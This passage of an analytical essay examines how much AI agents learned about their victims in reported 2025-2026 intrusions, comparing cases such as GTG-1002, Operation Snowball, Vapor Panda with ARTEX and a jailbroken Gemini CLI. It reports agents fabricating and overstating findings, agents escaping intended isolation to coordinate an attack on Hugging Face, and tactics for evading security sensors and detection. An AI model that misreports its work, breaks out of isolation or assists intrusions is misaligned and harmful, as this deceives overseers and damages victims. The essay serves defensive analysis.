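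Training also needs a reliable signal of success, which software tests and arithmetic problems provide. On a network, an agent can tell at once whether a login worked, but it may not learn for weeks whether the login made someone suspicious. If it trained only on the immediate result, it could learn to prefer actions that work at first but later get it caught.

Computing power is probably the least serious obstacle for small models. Each training stage in the July comparison took no more than an hour on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, which a well-funded criminal group could rent. A leading open model can have many times more than 8 billion weights and would need far more hardware. The group would also have to run its own copy afterwards. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that providers keep costs down by serving many customers with the same weights at once,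 which they can't do when each customer has different weights.

Companies that use models legitimately have another reason to keep the weights fixed. Gabe Goodhart of IBM told the company's magazine that people trust current models because what worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users, and each version would need its own safety checks.

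### What companies had deployed by late 2026

Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as predicting that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The *Overhang* essay, written early that year, said that no leading model could yet learn by updating its weights during use.

Commercial products have mostly offered training in rounds. In January, Datawizz (2026), a company that helps businesses build specialised models, announced a service that collects corrections and results from a model's daily work, turns them into training examples and tests the new version before release. The company calls this continuous learning but adds that it is "configurable, not always-on". Dotson (2026) reported in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* that Microsoft announced updates in November for the continuous improvement of agents.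 Continuous improvement doesn't necessarily mean new weights, since better notes and instructions also improve an agent.

Laboratories may have tested more than they have announced. But training in rounds doesn't require a breakthrough. In a reply to Patel's 2025 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo expected weekly and then daily fine-tuning to come before anything more elegant. An intruder with an open model could already try weekly fine-tuning. In a three-week intrusion, the model would get two updates before the final week, and it would still have to rely on its context or notes for anything it learned between them.

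## What AI agents retained in real intrusions

Public accounts of AI intrusions from 2025 and 2026 describe agents that kept what they learned in files, databases and transcripts rather than in retrained weights. To judge how well an agent knew its victim, a reader needs to know how long the intrusion lasted, what the agent stored about the victim, whether the agent or a human supplied that information, and whether the agent's later actions demonstrably used it. Investigators nearly always report the duration but seldom show that the stored information changed what the agent did.

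### Files that carried a campaign across several days

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. Its members chose the targets, and Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

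Claude kept structured text files on the services it had discovered, the credentials it had collected, the data it had copied and how far each attack had got. The harness also tracked the state of each attack. Anthropic says Claude kept its context across sessions over several days, so operators didn't have to reconstruct its progress by hand. The files also let one operator take over from another, and there were signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations.

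Some of this is target knowledge in the strict sense, since a list of which credentials open which services applies to only one company. But it is an inventory, and Anthropic mentions no notes on administrators' habits, business processes or what the defenders monitored. An agent can catalogue hundreds of services, as Claude did, without knowing how staff use them, such as which ones the finance staff open at the end of the month.

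Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries, so the group had to check everything. A false credential is easy to detect because the login fails, but a mistaken note that a document is secret could go unnoticed until someone who knows the subject reads it.

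People reviewed the work at certain points. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, then an operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the next step. In ten minutes, an operator can reject an implausible claim but can't check hundreds of entries. Anthropic doesn't say whether invented findings got into the files, or whether later sessions built on them as MemoryArena's agent built on its guess about Obama.

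### Two weeks inside a telecommunications provider

In November 2026 Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malicious software, described an attacker's working directory it had found open on the internet. The directory held more than 70 session transcripts and reports written by an AI agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent had spent over two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. Malbear calls the campaign Operation Snowball.

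The operator contributed little. They chose a range of addresses to attack, put three internal machines off limits and followed up on the agent's list of weaknesses. Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, told the newspaper Metro that some messages were only two words long, and that the operator mainly checked progress and set the next objective. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* retells her interview in Romanian. Most of what the agent knew about the provider must therefore have come from its own exploration. Its knowledge of the three forbidden machines may have come from the operator, unless the operator had read about them in the agent's reports.

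The transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of credentials, private keys and a healthcare organisation's directory of accounts and machines. In its reports, the agent also claimed to have reached subscribers' bills, what Malbear describes as millions of patient records, and about 80 backups from software that monitors customers' systems. The agent might have learned from the backups which machines the provider's staff monitor, but it is unclear from the coverage whether it read them. An agent's report of its own success is weak evidence after GTG-1002, and it is also unclear whether Malbear checked the claims with any victim or whether the agent got into all 13 organisations.

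Security software blocked the agent several times, and each time the agent changed its approach without instructions from the operator. A model can learn from feedback this way using only the last few lines of its context. It would be better evidence of memory if an agent met the same software on another machine ten days later and didn't repeat the blocked attempt.

The agent apparently did keep a score between sessions. Its instructions treated the campaign as a game with points for each system it got into, and its total stood at 3,725 when Pham found it. A running total requires a stored record, but a score contains almost no information about the victim.

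### Old knowledge from the operator

ARTEX, which Roh and colleagues tested against decoys, is better known for its use in real attacks. It is a harness rather than a model. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, a planner divides the intrusion into tasks for several agents, and a shared record holds what they discover. If one agent finds the mail server, the others can read its address in the record instead of searching for it.

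The security company CrowdStrike tracked a group it calls Vapor Panda, which it links to China. In the 11 days from 17 October 2026, a single ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*. The agents kept their findings in a shared graph, and in one intrusion the planning agents alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens. Much of that was probably re-reading. At the ratio in the earlier example of a million-token window, 1.4 billion input tokens would correspond to under 6 million new ones.

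The coverage of CrowdStrike's findings shows where the agent's useful knowledge came from in one intrusion, though it doesn't describe what was in the graph. At a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a copy of the mail server's directory from 2022. It contained keys that the organisation had probably not replaced since, and the agent used them to read staff mailboxes. In one person's sent mail, the agent found the settings for remote access. It combined these with another key, which the operator said came from a leak in 2024, and reached the internal network.

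This is the clearest published example of target knowledge changing what an agent did, because the agent could not have opened the mailbox with the right key by chance. The operator supplied both keys, and the agent found the settings in between. The directory was four years old, so the knowledge had outlasted any single intrusion, but it worked only because it was still accurate. CrowdStrike advises organisations to replace keys after any suspected exposure, including keys in old backups and directory exports (National Law Review, *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, 2026).

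Vapor Panda's operator also told the agents to list which machines ran security sensors and, in one case, to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). In the human cases, intruders left few traces of learning which machines were monitored. Agents can quickly list the installed sensors, but not who reads their alerts, and in this case the idea of listing them came from a person.

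### A break-in by hand, then a two-week pause

Kaspersky's case shows that the length of an intrusion can be misleading. The attackers targeted schools, universities or similar institutions in Latin America and Africa in September and October 2026. In the incident that Kaspersky reconstructed, people broke in manually through a database server and explored for about a day. Kaspersky reports no activity for the next two weeks. The attackers then installed an implant, a program that carries out commands from outside, and connected it to CyberStrikeAI, an open-source attack framework running on their own server.

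Three to four days later they controlled domain administrator accounts, which have power over nearly every Windows machine and account in a network. The last phase, in which they moved between computers and copied a database, took under an hour, according to Kaspersky's announcement in CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» представила первый подробный технический анализ реальной атаки на организации* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the agent explored the first machine in two minutes and mapped the network in about five hours.

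The agent's described activity adds up to about six hours, in an intrusion that lasted 18 or 19 days. The agent was not yet present during the two quiet weeks, so it learned nothing in that time. The attackers may have spent those weeks studying what they had copied or working on another victim.

The map probably helped the agent move through several machines so quickly in the final hour. The agent had either kept a record of where to go or could work it out again almost at once. An operator set the tasks, so a person could also have read the map and picked the route. Neither account describes what the framework saved or who consulted it.

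### Notes that a later session used

A much smaller operation provides better evidence of working memory. A Russian-speaking criminal used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to control eight computers in a dental clinic. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) summarises logs that the security company TrendAI recovered from more than 200 sessions between 19 March and 21 April 2026. A memory file loaded at the start of every session included an instruction to save any credentials the agent found.

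Before the criminal moved his control server, he had the agent write a two-page guide describing the old one. A new session read the guide, set up the replacement and fixed the faults, and the first move took six minutes. The session had little information besides the saved files, so the notes must have mattered. But the three files totaled only about 5 kilobytes, and they described the attacker's own equipment. The account gives no evidence that the agent understood the clinic's appointments, staff or billing after a month.

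Amazon found another kind of retention in attacks on universities in East Asia that began on 8 September 2026. The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework, and the operator gave them only a list of addresses and a goal. At one university, they collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites, archived pages and research papers. They then used them to try more than 30,000 combinations of names and passwords over more than six hours, without success, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026).

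The agents finally got in through a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program. They used it again in a later session to take full control of the machine, so this finding did carry over between sessions. The operator then connected them to a second university that ran the same program, so knowing about the flaw was closer to general skill than to knowledge of one target.

In another case, agents used what they knew of the target's naming conventions, something none of the human cases clearly documents. They guessed passwords from employees' identifiers and took over 85 accounts, according to an analysis by the company Dream that Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes. If an organisation builds passwords from staff numbers, anyone who sees the pattern can guess many of them, and seeing it doesn't take weeks.

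Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google found a folder called "memory" on an attacker's server in 2026, next to a file of instructions and another of accumulated knowledge. Shortly afterwards, the same directory became a dashboard for sorting more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. Managing a collection like that takes good record-keeping but doesn't require knowing any one victim well, so the folder alone doesn't prove that the attacker did.

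### A message board with 1,200 readers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

A board like this is external memory that many agents write to. One agent's discovery can reach all the others in minutes, so 1,200 agents can explore a network without all repeating the same searches, but mistakes spread too. The board also soon becomes too long for any agent to read in full. If the messages and files averaged 300 tokens, 70,000 of them would total 21 million tokens, about 20 full context windows, and each agent would have to choose which to retrieve.

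Agents that pool their findings can read and explore a network faster, but they still have to wait for the month-end closing. The published totals don't show how many agents acted on information from the board that they could not have found alone.

### The cases compared

| Case | How long | Stored about the victim | Who supplied it | Did later actions use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Sessions over several days; time per victim not given | Services, credentials, copied data, progress | Mostly the agent | Probably: work resumed from saved context |
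| Operation Snowball | Over two weeks, up to 14 organisations | Credentials, directory data, lists of weaknesses | Mostly the agent | Partly: the operator returned to the agent's list |
| Vapor Panda with ARTEX | 11 days, over 200 organisations | Shared graph, contents not described | Both | Yes, at the Greek government body |
| Kaspersky's CyberStrikeAI case | 3 to 4 days with the agent, after about 15 without | Not described; the agent mapped the network | Both, as far as the accounts show | Likely, but not shown |
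| Dental clinic | About a month, over 200 sessions | Credentials, by instruction; the main files described the attacker's server | The agent, at the operator's request | Yes, for the attacker's server |
| Universities attacked with Cairn | Nearly a day, plus later sessions | About 80 usernames and a software flaw | The agent; later a connection from the operator | Yes: the flaw worked, the usernames did not |
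| Hugging Face message board | A few days | Over 70,000 messages and files | Other agents | Not shown for particular messages |

None of these accounts describes an agent learning when an administrator works, how a payment gets approved or what a clerk would find odd. The agents may have learned such things without the investigators reporting it, just as investigators of the human cases may have left out naming conventions. Or the agents may not have needed to learn such things, because almost all of these attackers wanted credentials and data.

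### Two weeks or fourteen first days

Snowball's 70 transcripts average five for each of the 14 organisations, though the agent probably spent more time on the provider, its main target. But an agent that attacks a new organisation every day for two weeks never has more than a day to learn about any of them. The same applies to Vapor Panda's campaign, which covered 200 organisations in 11 days. Calling either campaign weeks of learning would require evidence that the agent did something on the last day that it could not have done on the first with the same access.

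Transcripts could show part of what an agent retained. An investigator could note when each fact about the provider first appears, then check whether later sessions use it or look it up again. If the agent found out on day 3 which machine holds the billing records and asked again on day 12, its memory had failed. The investigator could also count the steps the agent took to work out what an unfamiliar machine does. A fall from 20 steps in the first week to eight in the second would suggest growing familiarity, although the agent might have had better credentials by then or have reached easier machines.

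An investigator could run a stronger test with only the recovered files and the same model. The investigator would ask the model 50 questions about the provider's network, once with the notes from day 14 and once without, and check the answers against the transcripts. This would measure what the notes contain and whether the model can find it. Testing whether the notes improve the model's actions would require a copy of the network, which only the victim could provide.

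The coverage of Snowball doesn't compare early and late sessions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), CrowdStrike recovered similar material, including session histories and Claude's memory files, from an earlier ARTEX campaign against South Korean financial companies. The article doesn't describe what was in the memory files. Investigators have good reasons to keep such material private, because it can contain patients' data and working passwords, but they could publish counts without the text.

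### Whether speed can replace familiarity

The human cases suggested that an intruder who finishes before anyone reacts doesn't need to know the victim well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the strong claim that with AI "diverse target environments are made trivial to understand and adjust to". In one of its cases, criminals went from first access at a software company to bulk theft of its data in hours. In another, criminals used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

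Other investigators report similar times. The FBI warned in November that some ARTEX intrusions had gained privileged access in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). In a campaign that Google tracked, getting from the first compromised account to deep access usually took about four hours, and the fastest case took 15 minutes, according to @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* (2026). CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told a reporter that an intruder working by hand types up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

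Speed can make memory unnecessary for some facts. In one of Google's cases, an agent listed more than 110,000 entries in a company's directory. An agent that can repeat that listing at any time doesn't need to remember the machines' names, and a person who had spent a week learning them would have little advantage over it.

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports Google's finding that current AI agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre came to the same view and noted that such tools interact with almost everything they find. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that one group using the ARTEX AI framework produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins in a single run. Amazon's decoys recorded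 ARTEX agents for a month.

Some of the noise seems to have come from unfamiliarity with the target. In another of Google's cases, the attackers used a business application's notification feature to send a test message to more than 1,300 employees. Anyone who had worked there for a week would have expected a recipient to ask about it. Elsewhere, errors in the logs suggested that several agents had overwritten one another's work.

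Being noisy doesn't necessarily make an attack fail. Google points out that detecting an attack and stopping it are different things, and an alert that someone reads the next morning won't stop a theft that took three hours. The calculation changes with the length of the stay. Suppose defenders have a constant chance h of catching the intruder in any given hour, independently of the hours before. The chance of lasting t hours is then:

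(1 − h)ᵗ

If h, the hourly chance of being caught, is 10%, an intruder has a 73% chance of completing a three-hour theft but only an 8% chance of lasting a full day. For a 73% chance of lasting two years, or 17,520 hours, h would have to be about 1 in 55,000. The 10% is invented, and a real intruder can lower the risk by doing nothing for most of those hours. But the difference is so large that an agent tuned for speed can't expect to last two years by working the same way for longer.

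### Goals that take longer than an afternoon

Salt Typhoon, a group that the US links to China, had been inside American telecommunications companies for more than two years, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*. It stole call records and intercepted the calls and messages of particular people in government and politics. However fast it worked, it could collect later conversations only by keeping its access. Microsoft now lists Salt Typhoon among the users of ARTEX for tasks such as exploring networks and attacking credentials, but this doesn't show that agents maintain the group's long-term access.

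Imitating ordinary work also takes more than speed. The Carbanak thieves had to enter payments as a particular clerk would, and an agent that sends 1,500 commands an hour from that clerk's computer doesn't resemble a clerk. Slowing the agent down would be easy, but it would still have to know the clerk's usual routine, and the logs would already show how fast it worked in the first hour.

So the argument from speed is right about bulk theft, which human intruders could also carry out with little knowledge of the victim, and about extortion that relies on such theft. It doesn't apply to long espionage, fraud that has to look routine, or sabotage prepared now for use in a later crisis. Intruders still pursue these goals. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Mandiant report spots faster, stealthier cyberattacks*, reports that investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident response company, saw both rapid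 hand-offs between criminal groups and intrusions that stayed hidden for years.

The trade-off between speed and stealth may also be temporary. ARTEX doesn't try to hide by default, though its users can change this. Google expects stealth to improve, and a Russian espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report was already working on it. The group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware if they did. The group also set up its access to victims' WhatsApp accounts so that the owners wouldn't notice it reading their messages. But an intruder can prepare this kind of stealth without knowing how a particular ministry runs, because it is aimed at widely used products.

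A stealthier agent would have to work more slowly, so memory would matter more. It would rely on its notes for months, because it could no longer list the whole directory again each time it was unsure of a name without risking detection.

### Who reports these intrusions and which ones they find

Most of the companies that investigate these attacks sell protection against them, so they gain when attacks sound new and clever. CrowdStrike reported that an operator was looking for machines without CrowdStrike's sensor, and it recommends installing such sensors everywhere. Kaspersky's announcement names the Kaspersky product that detected the attack. Palo Alto Networks lists 15 of its own products and services next to *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026). These interests don't make the findings false, and the advice may well be good.

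SiliconANGLE reports that Meyers, speaking at CrowdStrike's own conference, described an agent that ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes and said "we were watching it learn in real time". An agent that reads an error message and tries something else has learned in a sense, but the remark doesn't show whether the agent would remember any of it the next day.

Headline numbers also need checking. CrowdStrike told reporters that Vapor Panda had compromised about 140 organisations, including intrusions it was only moderately confident about. It had confirmed what the attackers did inside the networks of only nine. Anthropic has different interests, because its reports let it show that it catches misuse and also advertise how capable its models are. It sees only what attackers do with Claude.

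Which cases become public depends on chance and carelessness. Malbear found Snowball because the attacker had left a directory open, and Amazon learned of the university attacks from a Cairn server that had no password. CybersecAsia (2026) reports that another campaign came to light only because an agent exposed its own working files by mistake. GTG-1002 used a commercial model whose developer could monitor its accounts.

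An operator who runs an open model on a private server and secures its files would leave neither kind of evidence. Defenders might still find the intrusion, but they would see only the commands that reached their machines, and Kaspersky notes that these look much like those of any other attack. The published cases therefore mostly cover agents that worked quickly for careless operators. Operators patient enough to give an agent time to learn a network are also the least likely to leave its notes where a researcher can read them.
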